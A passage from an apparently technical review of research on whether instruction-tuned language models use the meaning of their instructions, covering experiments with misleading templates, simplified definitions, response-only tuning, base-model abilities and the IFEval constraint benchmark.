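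Models tuned on only definitions or only examples did poorly when given the other. The model tuned on definitions scored 36.4 when given only examples, 13 points below the model tuned on examples, which in turn scored 22.4 when given only a definition. A model that had learned to work out the task from any adequate description should not have this problem. Models tuned with both definitions and examples could handle either. However, the model tuned on examples gained 3 points when a definition was added to its usual prompt, so the definition was evidently of some use alongside examples, even though the model had never seen one in tuning.

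### Replacing the instruction with a wrong one

These experiments show that removing the whole instruction hurts performance. They do not show that the model uses the instruction's meaning, because a sentence with a different meaning might have worked as well. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested whether models use that meaning with more than 30 templates for NLI. They reasoned that a person should do better with an informative instruction than with a misleading instruction, an irrelevant remark or no instruction.

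The experiment used at least five templates in each of five categories on RTE and scored the models by rank classification, with "yes" and "no" as the only answers. For each category, the table gives a sample of the text between the premise and the hypothesis. The last three columns show whether the instructive templates scored significantly higher than that category in the zero-shot test.

| Category | Sample text | T0, 3B | T0, 11B | T0++, 11B |
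|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" | – | – | – |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" | No | No | Yes |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Irrelevant | "If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong." | No | Yes | Yes |
| Null | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The smallest model did no better with a proper instruction than with a question about sports news. Larger models and those tuned on more datasets were more sensitive to the wording, and T0++ distinguished all the categories of template. Even so, T0++ did very well with some absurd templates. It scored 78% on RTE with "Is that grammatically correct?" between the two sentences, the same as with "Are we justified in saying". Every sentence in RTE is grammatical, so a model that followed the grammar template would always answer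 "yes" and score 52.7%. T0++ also scored 72% with a remark that inflections are annoying.

On the grammar template, T0++ clearly fails the first condition for using an instruction, because its answers mostly stayed the same when the meaning changed. A model following the instruction would have judged the grammar. Template retrieval would produce something like the actual result, since T0++ was trained on many yes/no questions about pairs of texts, including BoolQ, and the prompt looks like one of them.

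The comparisons between categories are less decisive. In the zero-shot test each template yields one score, so five or ten templates per category can reveal only large differences. The 3-billion-parameter T0 also had a median of only 64% on RTE in the T0 team's own tests, which leaves bad templates little room to lower the score. Webson and Pavlick acknowledge that a non-significant result does not prove there is no difference, and they base their argument on how small the differences were.

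They also ran many tests they call few-shot, though not in the sense used so far. They trained each model further on 4 to 256 labelled NLI examples, all in the same template, and measured how quickly it improved. GPT-3 instead received the examples in its prompt. Every model learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones, on every dataset they tried. These tests are weaker evidence about held-out task types, because labelled examples can teach the task whatever the template's wording.

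Webson and Pavlick conclude that the models were not simply ignoring the template, because the models did much worse with null templates than with the others. Some text between the sentences evidently helped, even when it was irrelevant to the task.

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, changed the solved examples in the tuning data rather than the templates. They tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on Super-NaturalInstructions. Each prompt contained a task definition and one example, and in the altered version the example had the right form but a wrong answer. For the analogy "soda : can. water : ?", the correct answer is "bottle", and the altered example might give "river".

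With up to 50 training items per task, models tuned on wrong examples did almost as well as models tuned on correct ones. At 200 items per task, correct examples gave a slight advantage. Wrong examples in the test prompts, however, lowered every model's score, and the biggest losses, of more than 20 points, were mostly on analogies and similar word-to-word tasks. So the models did use the examples at test time, even though wrong examples in tuning had done little harm. Presumably they had learned during pretraining to copy a pattern from an example, and tuning on wrong examples did not remove that ability.

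### What a definition has to contain

In another experiment, Kung and Peng kept correct examples but reduced the task definitions to lists of the possible answers. One task in Super-NaturalInstructions gives the model the beginning and end of a story with two possible middles. The original definition is an instruction to give the number of the middle that makes the story incoherent, and the simplified one is "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks with written answers, they deleted the definition altogether. They tuned and tested models on these versions, using 10 to 800 training items per task.

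Kung and Peng found that models tuned on simplified task definitions did almost as well as models tuned on the full definitions, on both classification and written answers. The untuned model had a ROUGE-L score of 22, compared with 46 after tuning on simplified definitions and wrong examples. Kung and Peng conclude that much of the gain from tuning can come from superficial patterns. When they repeated the simplification on T0's data with a 3-billion-parameter model, it scored 60.7 with simplified prompts and 61.9 with the originals.

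The simplified prompts still included two solved examples. A model that sees two stories, each with the number of its implausible middle, can infer the task from them. In Wang and colleagues' table, the definition adds only 5 points to a prompt with two examples, so simplifying it could not have lowered scores much. According to the paper, the simplified definitions and the wrong examples were tested separately, each with the other part of the prompt left intact. The results show that a full definition is mostly redundant when the prompt includes good examples, but not that models can do new tasks with no description of any kind.

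In one test task, the models had to say what a number in a text refers to, and "REFERENCE" was the right kind of answer for 94% of the test items. Neither model got any of these answers exactly right, but the model with the full definition answered "REFERENCE" 55% of the time and the other model 4% of the time, which gave the first a ROUGE-L score 33.8 points higher. Kung and Peng suspect the first model gave this answer more often because the word appears eight times in the definition, which would be a very shallow way to use the definition.

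*Did You Read the Instructions?* (Yin, Vig and colleagues, 2023) analyzed task definitions in finer detail. The researchers labeled each sentence, or part of one, in the English definitions of Super-NaturalInstructions with one of eight kinds of content: the main description of the input, further details of the input, the action to perform, mentions of the input within the action, the main description of the output, further details of the output, the list of labels, and the meaning of the labels. For example, in a task that asks which of two texts is simpler, a sentence telling the model to output "Text one" if the first is simpler explains the meaning of a label. The researchers then deleted chosen kinds of content from all the definitions, tuned a new model on the result, and tested it with the same content missing.

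The table shows ROUGE-L scores for a T5 model with 3 billion parameters on 76 tasks held out of training. Every prompt contained two solved examples.

| Definition | Classification | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 70.8 | 41.2 |
| Without additional details of input and output | 66.7 | 40.6 |
| Without any description of the input | 64.9 | 41.9 |
| Without the list of labels | 60.5 | 36.1 |
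| Without the meaning of the labels | 61.3 | 37.0 |
| Without any label information | 55.3 | 35.5 |
| Full, with the words in random order | 64.1 | 37.3 |
| None | 55.6 | 36.0 |
| Task category, reasoning type, domain and label list | 73.4 | 39.2 |
| No model (random label or copied input) | 53.4 | 28.9 |

Label information matters most. Without it, the model does no better on classification than with no definition, and only about two points better than picking a label at random. Removing descriptions of the input lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's classification score by 6 points, although Yin and colleagues conclude that these descriptions are unnecessary. Their conclusion does hold for the written answers and for their smaller T5.

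On classification tasks, a definition with its words in random order still gave more than half the improvement of the full definition. Much of the benefit therefore comes from individual words, regardless of their order. A short form with four entries, including a task category and a label list such as "Yes, No", did slightly better than the full definition on classification and slightly worse on written answers. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of listing the possible outputs, because the form also names the kind of task, as FLAN's tags did.

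Yin and colleagues also shortened task definitions automatically, deleting each phrase whose removal did not lower an already tuned model's score on 100 labelled examples of the task. The shortened definitions kept 41% of the words for the 3-billion-parameter model, and its score on other examples of the same tasks rose from 50.3 to 53.1. The method often deleted even main verbs, such as those naming the action. Because it uses labelled examples of the test task to choose a prompt, part of the increase comes from selection, as when picking the best of many templates.

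### How far output space explains the results

The experiments that seem to conflict removed different information. FLAN's bare inputs and the identifiers in Super-NaturalInstructions removed nearly all information about the task, including which answers it allows. Webson and Pavlick's templates could have any wording, but the scoring allowed only "yes" and "no". Kung and Peng's simplified definitions kept the labels. Both sets of results would hold if an instruction mainly specifies the allowed answers, because removing it should then do a lot of harm, while distorting the rest of it should do little.

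Kung and Peng tested this idea by scoring a method that knows the permitted labels and picks one at random. On the classification tasks it got 42.6% exactly right. The untuned T5 got 12.8%, largely because only 27% of its outputs were permitted labels at all. After tuning on a single item from each training task, 97% were permitted labels and the score was 43%, level with guessing. With 200 items per task it reached 52%. The share of the total gain that a guesser would also have made is

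(42.6 − 12.8) / (52 − 12.8) ≈ 76%

The same calculation gives about 70% for LLaMA-7B, a Meta base model whose score rose from 4.4% to 59.2% after the researchers tuned it on Super-NaturalInstructions. Learning to answer in the required form could account for most of both models' measured improvement on classification. But the models also finished 9 and 17 points above guessing, which learning the output space can't explain.

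The idea also helps to explain T0's low score on these tasks. Only 65% of its answers on the classification tasks were permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted it to those labels, its accuracy rose from 34.0% to 51.3%. T0 was therefore more capable than its original score indicated, and the main obstacle in classification was the form of the answer. On tasks with written answers, which have no fixed set of labels to restrict it to, its ROUGE-L stayed at 27.4.

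Yin and colleagues found more mixed results when they divided the classification tasks by whether the labels had appeared in tuning. The table shows how the score changed when they removed one kind of label information.

| Labels | List of labels removed | Meaning of labels removed |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in tuning | +0.1 | −13.2 |
| Not seen in tuning | −15.9 | −6.1 |

The first column is what one would expect if the definition supplies the output space, since a model needs the list of labels when they are new but not when they are "yes" and "no". The second column doesn't fit that explanation, because the model lost 13 points on familiar labels when the definition no longer explained what they stood for. "Yes" can mean that one sentence follows from another, that two sentences mean the same or that a review is favourable, and the model was using the definition to tell which applied, even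 with two solved examples in the prompt. Among these experiments, this is the best evidence that a model uses an instruction's meaning in a fairly demanding sense.

In Webson and Pavlick's zero-shot NLI tests, every template had the same output space, and guessing would score about 50%. T0++ scored 78% with a question about grammar in the template. Neither the output space nor the meaning of the instruction explains the 28-point difference. The model must have judged whether one sentence supports the other from the two sentences and their arrangement.

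FLAN's results on written answers also don't fit the narrow idea that instructions help only by listing the possible labels. Closed-book question answering and translation have no such list, yet their scores fell most when instructions were removed from tuning. On translation, the model tuned and tested with tags instead of instructions scored 9 BLEU points below FLAN, even though the tags named the target language, which could be considered part of the output space. On HellaSwag, by contrast, T0 did much better with no instruction at all.

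Webson and Pavlick found a further sign that the choice of answer words matters. They replaced "yes" and "no" with related pairs such as "agree" and "disagree" and arbitrary pairs such as "cat" and "dog", and also swapped the two words. After training on 32 examples, ALBERT, a small Google model, was 22 points more accurate when "yes" meant entailment than when "no" did. T0 learned faster from the question "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" with the usual answers than from a sensible question answered by "cat" or "dog". Two prompts can define the possible answers equally clearly and still give very different results, because the model has already learned associations with the words. Treating the output space as only a list of options ignores these associations.

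The output space therefore explains a large part of the score on classification, especially for small models tuned on little data, and solved examples explain why so much of a definition can be removed without lowering the score. Neither explains the role of label meanings or the results on tasks with written answers. The tests with simplified definitions understate how much instructions matter when a prompt contains nothing else.

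### Larger and later models

Wording mattered more for larger models. Yin and colleagues found that a full definition raised ROUGE-L over no definition by 1.5 points for BART-large (about 400 million parameters), 4.0 points for T5 (770 million) and 9.4 points for T5 (3 billion). The additional details raised the largest model's score by about 1.5 points but made no difference to the smaller models. Likewise, only the largest and most widely tuned T0 model distinguished sensible templates from all the other categories.

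Kung and Peng extended their test to 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. LLaMA-7B lost 2.6 points on classification and 3.1 on written answers when they tuned and tested it with simplified definitions. They also tested Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned on 52,000 instructions with answers from an OpenAI model, without tuning it on Super-NaturalInstructions. When they simplified the definitions at test time, its scores fell by 3.4 points on classification and 9.6 on written answers (from 44.4 to 34.8). Alpaca's tuning data covers a much wider range of requests, which may have made it depend more on the instruction's content. It had also never been tuned on simplified prompts, so some of the drop may reflect an unfamiliar format.

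Both teams caution against applying their conclusions to larger models. Kung and Peng add that the base model may already have some understanding of instructions, which an experiment on tuning data would not detect. Apart from GPT-3, LaMDA-PT and the FLAN models tuned from it, every model in these tests has at most 11 billion parameters, so the results reflect an early stage of instruction tuning. They don't establish how much the far larger assistants of 2026 depend on wording, although the trend with size suggests that they depend on it more.

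### A task that requires the instruction

Most of these tests use language tasks in which the input already reveals much about what to do. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) instead uses an artificial task in which a model cannot find the output without reading the instruction. The instruction is a rule for replacing one string of letters with another, and the input is a longer string. If the rule is "replace ab with xyz" and the input is "ccabd", the output is "ccxyzd". If the rule is "replace cc with q", the output for the same input is "qabd".

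The researchers trained small models from scratch, with six layers of the GPT-2 design, on a million examples. They varied the number of rules, so that a model with more rules saw fewer inputs for each:

number of rules × inputs per rule = 1,000,000

Each model was then tested on 100,000 examples with new rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never applied new ones correctly, even with over 3,000 inputs per training rule. Accuracy rose abruptly at around 400 rules, and models trained on 1,000 or more always succeeded, even with very few inputs per rule. In this setting, a model learns either to apply the rule in its prompt or to apply only the rules it trained on, depending on how varied those training rules were. The Super-NaturalInstructions results also favor training on many tasks over many examples of each.

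In a second version, some rules did not apply to the input, and the correct output was the unchanged input. Models trained on few rules always copied the input, which was correct only when the rule did not apply. A test with many such items would have made these models look competent.

The variety of rules in training mattered as well as their number. Zhang and colleagues trained models only on rules with heavily patterned strings, such as letters repeated three times in a row. These models could apply new rules with equally patterned strings but scored zero on less patterned ones. Combining repeated letters with repeated sequences did not help, but adding mirrored sequences as a third kind let the models handle unrestricted strings. Models trained on only one or two kinds had learned something narrower than how to follow rules in general.

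The researchers also tested a pretrained model, Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters. It could already replace strings, so they gave it the harder task of replacing a word in a sentence and then encrypting the new word by shifting each letter along the alphabet. When tuned on few distinct instructions, it solved only cases where the word to be replaced was not in the sentence, so nothing had to change. It did better when tuned on more varied instructions.

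The numbers of rules needed are specific to this set-up and don't show how many language tasks a chat assistant needs. Every test rule is also a replacement rule, so the rules are new tasks of a trained type, not a held-out type. The study does show that training can make a model depend on its instruction when the data leave no other way to get the answer. Natural datasets seldom meet that condition. If a model can get most answers right in tuning from two sentences and the options "yes" and "no", it can reduce its errors a good deal without making much use of the sentence that describes the task.

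## Abilities the model has before instruction tuning

Ability selection, like template retrieval, holds that a model handles a new task with a procedure it already has, but on this account the model learned the procedure in pretraining, not in tuning. If a_1, …, a_n are the abilities of the base model, the claim for a held-out task t is

M(I_t, x) ≈ a_k(x), where k = σ(I_t, x)

Here σ stands for whatever in the network determines which ability is used for a given instruction and input. Tuning changes σ but not the abilities.

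Web text contains many film reviews next to star ratings, for example, so a base model has probably learned to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Under ability selection, a model tuned only on translation and summarisation could still classify reviews when asked, even though no tuning task was similar. A task's distance from the tuning tasks should therefore matter less than under template retrieval, though it may still matter.

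Ability selection also implies that a tuned model should not succeed at a held-out task type that its base model cannot do under any prompt. This is hard to test because nobody can try every prompt, so a base model's failure shows only that the researchers' prompts did not work.

### Training on answers without questions

The improvement that He and colleagues saw within 160 examples suggests that tuning has little to teach. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, went further and removed the instructions from the tuning data. They used LIMA, a set of 1,030 requests with carefully chosen answers, and two base models with 7 billion parameters, Llama-2 and OLMo. Ordinary instruction tuning minimises the first quantity below, and their method, response tuning, minimises the second:

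instruction tuning: −log p(response | instruction)
response tuning: −log p(response | empty text)

A response-tuned model sees what good answers look like but never sees which request an answer belongs to.

Hewitt and colleagues evaluated the models with AlpacaEval 2, in which another language model picks the better of two answers to the same request, with a correction for length. They compared each model with a version of the same base model tuned on LIMA in the ordinary way, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Untuned Llama-2 won 2.4% of its comparisons, and response-tuned Llama-2 won 43.3%. For OLMo, the figures were 4.7% and 43.7%.

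Hewitt and colleagues checked three ways information about the instructions could have leaked in. First, the prompt format marks where the user's text ends and the assistant's begins, and the word "assistant" might prompt an answer. With neutral letters as markers, Llama-2 still won 41.8% of comparisons. Second, slightly under 10% of LIMA's answers begin by rephrasing the request, which could teach the model to connect answers to requests. With most of the rephrasing removed, OLMo won 43.3%. Third, the base models could already have seen instruction data in pretraining. Meta has not published Llama-2's pretraining data, but OLMo's developers did not intentionally include any instruction data, and the two models had similar results. OLMo will still have seen web pages with questions and answers, which are the source of the ability according to ability selection.

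This seems to conflict with FLAN, where tuning on bare inputs and outputs gave no improvement on held-out task types. The kind of output may explain the difference. LIMA's answers are full pieces of writing, and a base model mostly needs to learn to write one instead of continuing the request. Many of FLAN's outputs are short labels, which reveal almost nothing about the task without a description. LIMA's answers also cover many kinds of request, so response tuning leaves out the instructions but does not hold out task types.

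Hewitt and colleagues also measured directly whether base models connect requests with answers. They took two requests with their answers from another instruction dataset and checked whether

p(response | instruction) > p(response′ | instruction)

where response′ is the answer to the other request. The inequality held for 80.4% of pairs in untuned Llama-2 and 77.4% after instruction tuning, and for OLMo the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Guessing would give 50%. A base model can pass this test and still not follow instructions, because it may give an even higher probability to some text that is not an answer at all, such as a second request.

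The test is fairly easy, however, because a model could match answers to requests by subject alone. It could pair a request for a tiramisu recipe with an answer about mascarpone without detecting that the request was for a recipe. Passing the test therefore does not show that a base model can distinguish a request to summarise an article from a request to translate it.

### Training on one narrow task

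In a second experiment, Hewitt and colleagues restored the instructions but tuned each model on only one kind of task. The five datasets contained poems with their titles, recipes, short Python programs, solutions to school maths problems (from the GSM8K dataset), and chess games, with the two players' ratings as input. The table shows percentage win rates against the instruction-tuned model.

| Tuned on | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
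|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | – | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Python programs | 374 | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Maths solutions | 1,000 | 23.7 | 30.3 |

Asked how the US states got their names, a model tuned only on poems explained in prose that most names come from geographical features or early settlers. It would have written a poem if models always applied the procedure from their nearest tuning task. A model tuned on recipes answered with a list, putting a hyphen before each state as its recipes do before each ingredient. Neither model's tuning data contained a procedure for answering the question, so the content of the answers must have come from pretraining.

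The maths-tuned model's style still depended on how similar a request was to its tuning data. Hewitt and colleagues used embeddings to compare the LIMA requests with the maths problems. When a request closely resembled a maths problem, the model answered in the style and notation of the maths solutions. For most other requests, the only trace of the tuning was that the model ended its response with four hash signs and a whole number, as every maths solution in its tuning data did. Template retrieval thus describes the model's behaviour on requests close to the tuning data, but ability selection describes it better on more distant ones.

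The chess-tuned models are the exception, since nearly all their outputs were chess games. The researchers suspect this is because chess games begin with one of very few moves, which makes the opening easy to learn as a fixed response. The training inputs may also have contributed, since pairs of ratings don't look like requests and gave the model no practice in answering them.

These win rates show something weaker than full instruction following. The poem-tuned Llama-2 lost more than three quarters of its comparisons, and the researchers treat a win rate above about 10% as a sign of reasonable responses. AlpacaEval judges the quality of answers to general requests, so it doesn't show whether a poem-tuned model could do NLI or any other task type with a single correct label.

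#### Three rules instead of training

The last experiment in the paper involved no training. Hewitt and colleagues multiplied the base model's probability for each next word w, given the text so far, by a probability computed from hand-written rules:

p(w | text) ∝ p_base(w | text) · p_rules(w | text)

One rule makes ending the answer more likely as it gets longer, another penalises words the answer already contains, and a third raises or lowers the probability of 15 particular words and symbols by fixed amounts. Llama-2 with these rules won 24.4% of its comparisons, about as many as the best narrowly tuned version. Removing any one of the rules lowered the win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

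The rules depend only on the word under consideration and the answer so far, not on the request, so whatever links the answer to the request must come from the base model. This is perhaps the paper's clearest evidence for ability selection, although the researchers adjusted the rules by hand on a validation set and many of the answers were mediocre.

### Base models with solved examples

If tuning adds no abilities, a tuned model and its base model should succeed and fail at the same tasks, provided the base model gets solved examples to show it what to do. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested this by tuning 90 models based on Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B. In the main experiment they drew 20,000 examples from 37 of FLAN's datasets. The table shows accuracy for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 on five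 BIG-bench tasks outside the task types in the tuning data.

| Task | Chance | Base model, no examples | Base model, solved examples | Tuned model, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about everyday social situations | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Working out the order of objects | 20 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| Understanding characters in short stories | 50 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 50.2 |
| Judging what caused an event | 50 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 46.5 |
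| Following seven objects as they change places | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |

The last two columns of the table are close in every row. Similarly, on GSM8K, the base model's score rose from 0.7 to 58.2 with examples, and the tuned model scored 51.0. The researchers conclude that tuning gave the model no ability that the base model lacked. However, the agreement rests on a few informative tasks, because both versions score at about chance on three of the five tasks in the table, as any two weak models would.

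Bigoulaeva and colleagues also found a statistically significant rank correlation between the scores of tuned and base models across all their test tasks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the tasks differ in difficulty, chance level and scoring. For example, almost any model will usually have a lower BLEU score on translation than accuracy on a two-way choice. The scores of two models are therefore likely to correlate across these tasks even if the models have different abilities.

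The team also tuned some models to write solved examples of the requested task before answering, then gave those examples to the base model. On the questions about social situations, the base model scored 54.1 with these examples, 36.9 with no examples and 63.7 with real ones. The tuned model evidently recognised the unfamiliar task well enough to write useful examples of it.

#### NLI at four distances from the tuning data

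The same study includes a test of how much distance from the tuning data matters, using two NLI datasets. MNLI has three answers. QNLI has two, and the model must judge whether a text contains the answer to a question. Bigoulaeva and colleagues tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 in four ways:

- on the target dataset and on every task type other than NLI;
- on the other NLI dataset and on every task type other than NLI;
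- on every task type other than NLI;
- only on tasks with written outputs, such as translation and summarisation.

The scores are averages over three runs. The listed answer most similar to the model's output counts as the model's choice. The last row shows the untuned model's scores with solved examples.

| Tuning data | QNLI (chance 50) | MNLI (chance 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Target dataset included | 74.4 | 64.8 |
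| Related NLI dataset included | 68.0 | 56.5 |
| Other task types only | 66.3 | 51.2 |
| Written-output tasks only | 54.3 | 37.6 |
| No tuning, solved examples in the prompt | 51.5 | 41.5 |

Scores fall with each step away from the target, as template retrieval predicts. On both datasets the largest drop, 12 to 14 points, comes from removing the remaining classification and comprehension tasks, not from removing NLI. Including the related NLI dataset raised the QNLI score by only 1.7 points on average across three runs, with changes of +7.6, +0.1 and −2.7 points. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that the trend is not statistically significant, which they attribute to testing so few target tasks.

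The large drop has two plausible explanations. Tasks with written outputs give no practice in choosing from a list of answers, so a model tuned only on them may be able to answer in that form without tending to do so. Alternatively, the other task types contain close relatives of NLI, probably including BoolQ, whose prompts in FLAN look much like NLI prompts. The researchers sorted tasks by FLAN's clusters, not by measured similarity, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

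The last row fits poorly with the study's main conclusion. A model tuned without any NLI datasets beat the base model, which was given solved examples, by 15 points on QNLI and 10 on MNLI. Either tuning on other tasks added to the model's abilities, or the examples did not bring out everything the base model could do. In the second case, a base model's score with examples is only a lower limit on its abilities, so it does not show the most that tuning could achieve.

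Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining data sets the limits of what a tuned model can solve, with some influence from the tuning data. They also argue that fears of models reaching far beyond their training are overstated. Their experiments support the first conclusion moderately well for light tuning of models with up to 13 billion parameters, but can't support the second because it concerns much larger models and much more extensive later training.

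### Familiar, altered and medical problems

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared eight newer and larger base models, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, with their instruction-tuned versions. The familiar problems came from GSM8K and the harder Math-500. The less familiar ones came from Math-Perturb Hard, which alters Math-500 problems so that memorised solution patterns no longer work, and MedCalc, which consists of clinical calculations. A model got credit for a problem if any of its 20 attempts was correct.

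The table gives results for the four largest pairs, in per cent of problems solved, with the base model's score first.

| Model pair | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, eight examples | MedCalc, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 / 67.0 | 96.2 / 97.4 | 70.1 / 60.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.8 / 58.2 | 95.4 / 91.5 | 51.7 / 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 / 69.9 | 97.1 / 95.8 | 63.0 / 65.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 / 67.6 | 97.9 / 95.8 | 76.2 / 70.1 |

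Without examples, the base model won in seven of the eight pairs on GSM8K and six of the eight on MedCalc. Munjal and colleagues conclude that the gains from instruction tuning don't reliably carry over to a new domain. But in three pairs the base model's lead is several times larger on GSM8K's familiar school maths than on MedCalc's medical calculations, and in a fourth the tuned model wins on MedCalc, so the change of domain can't be the main cause of the gap in these four pairs.

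The method of sampling is a more likely cause. For base models, the researchers started each of the 20 attempts with a different first word. For tuned models, they drew 20 samples at a very low temperature, which makes the samples nearly identical. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of getting credit is

1 − (1 − p)^20

A model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt has an 88% chance of getting it right at least once in 20 independent attempts. If all 20 attempts are the same, the chance stays at 10%. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not apply the same sampling to the base and tuned models. The tuned models also had to put their reasoning and answer in a fixed data format, whereas a small separate model extracted the answers from the base models' free text.

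Some of the MedCalc scores also look like errors. The base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama-3-3B have identical scores in six of the seven problem categories. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B, given one solved example, has the same scores in all seven categories as the base version of Qwen3-8B given none. Different models are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so the MedCalc results need checking before anyone relies on them.

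We can learn little about the effect of tuning from the altered problems, because the researchers report scores on them only for tuned models. Llama-3-70B fell from 59.8 on Math-500 to 22.2 on the altered set, and Kimi-K2 fell from 94.2 to 76.3. These drops could come from tuning, from problems memorised in pretraining or from harder questions. The size of the drop also depends on the grading program. Qwen3-14B fell from 78.0 to 39.8 under one program and from 84.4 to 68.1 under another.

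The comparison supports ability selection in one respect. A base model that finds a correct solution in 20 varied attempts has the ability to solve the problem, even if a single attempt would rarely succeed. The tuned models also had abilities they did not use when given only an instruction. Llama-3-70B's score on GSM8K rose from 58.2 to 91.5 when its prompt included eight solved examples.

### How much information the base model lacks

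Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to measure this difference. The hypothesis in their title is close to ability selection: it holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training only brings it to the surface. They define the complexity of a task T at a score δ, for a model with parameters θ, as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it can use the model:

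C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

If a short program is enough to make a model perform a task, the model already contains most of what the task needs. No method can compute the exact length of the shortest such program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and used their lengths as upper limits. Some programs contained a compressed prompt, and others contained a compressed set of training examples or a small adapter.

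A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph of text, raised the pretrained 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without such help, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. With the same methods, the 7-billion-parameter model's best score on GSM8K rose from 1.1% before any training to 67.6% after pretraining. On IFEval, which checks whether answers meet explicit requirements on their form, it rose from 26.6% to 68.5%.

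However, reaching the pretrained model's best score on IFEval took about 25 million bits (3 megabytes) of information, thousands of times more than any ordinary instruction contains. After the later training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference. A short description was thus enough to get the good performance that pretraining had made possible.

Two details weaken the result as evidence that later training only selects existing abilities. The later training included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval, so the tuned models had practised these tasks. It also raised the best score that any program reached, for example from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K for the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3. Tuning that only selected existing abilities would not obviously do this, although a better program for the pretrained model may exist. The study also attributes the abilities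 to pretraining as a whole and does not trace them to particular documents.

### How the model picks an ability

Even if every ability comes from pretraining, ability selection only partly explains how a model handles a held-out task. In the notation above, the experiments so far provide evidence about the abilities a_k but little about σ. A base model that can both summarise and translate an article needs some way to tell which task an instruction specifies, and calling this step "selection" does not explain how it works. The account can also be made to fit almost any success, since one can always claim afterwards that the model already had the ability.

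Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, looked for the selection step inside OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They used pairs of tasks with the same input and different instructions, which rules out matching by subject. Given "cold", one instruction asks for the comparative form, "colder", and the other asks for the opposite, "hot". They recorded the network's internal state at the last token of the instruction and inserted it into a run in which the model received only the input. The correct answer moved up in the model's ranking, so that state carries usable information about the task, which the network forms before reading the input.

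Base models have such states too. A simple classifier could tell from the state which of the eight test tasks an instruction described, with over 98% accuracy in both base and tuned models. Base models therefore already distinguish instructions that ask for different things about the same input. This test is more demanding than Hewitt and colleagues' comparison of answers to unrelated requests.

The researchers then traced which attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) carried information from the instruction to the answer. These heads were nearly the same across tasks in the early layers but differed in the later ones. The researchers conclude that the model's internal state at the end of the instruction determines which later part of the network processes the input, and that this requires instruction tuning. They think a base model represents the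 task, but that this representation does not determine which procedure the model applies.

If this is right, it gives σ a physical basis and explains why tuning is necessary. The evidence for the second point is thin. Memory limits restricted the tracing to the 1-billion-parameter models, and the method shows which heads are active without intervening on them. Inserting the state also improved the ranking of the right answer in base models, so they make at least some use of it. The tasks were short, with one-word answers and a clear separation between instruction and input.

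It is also still unclear how a model chooses which ability to use. It might go by what the instruction means or by cues such as the layout of the input and the words "yes" and "no", and on most tests both lead to the same answer. T0++ followed the cues on Webson and Pavlick's question about grammar. In the adjective tasks, models followed the instruction, but an adjective does not suggest its comparative more strongly than its opposite, so no cue competed with the instruction.

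## Output constraints held out of training

Holding out a whole task type is hardly practical for chat assistants because their training data is not sorted by task. An output constraint, a checkable demand on the form of an answer, is much easier to hold out. Researchers can attach the same constraint to a request for a poem, a recipe or a summary, so they don't need to classify requests by task. They can also invent constraints that few people have asked for, such as using only words whose length is a prime number.

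### How a program checks a constraint

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts built from 25 kinds of constraint. Typical ones are a minimum number of words, a keyword that must appear a given number of times, an answer entirely in capital letters and an answer without commas. For each kind, a short program takes the response and returns a verdict:

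is_followed(response, constraint) = 1 if the response meets the constraint, otherwise 0

To check the ban on commas, the program only has to search for a comma, but other checks are more fragile. If a prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the formatting marks make an exact comparison fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a loose score beside the strict one. For the loose score, the program repeats the check after removing formatting marks, the first line, the last line and every combination of these, and accepts the response if any version passes. This can let through a response that is too long, since deleting a line shortens it.

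GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of the prompts by the strict measure, and Google's PaLM 2 Small did so in 43.1%. The program does not check the quality of the answers. Some constraints are also nearly impossible to break, such as a 487-word limit on a prompt that asks who built the first artificial ice rink.

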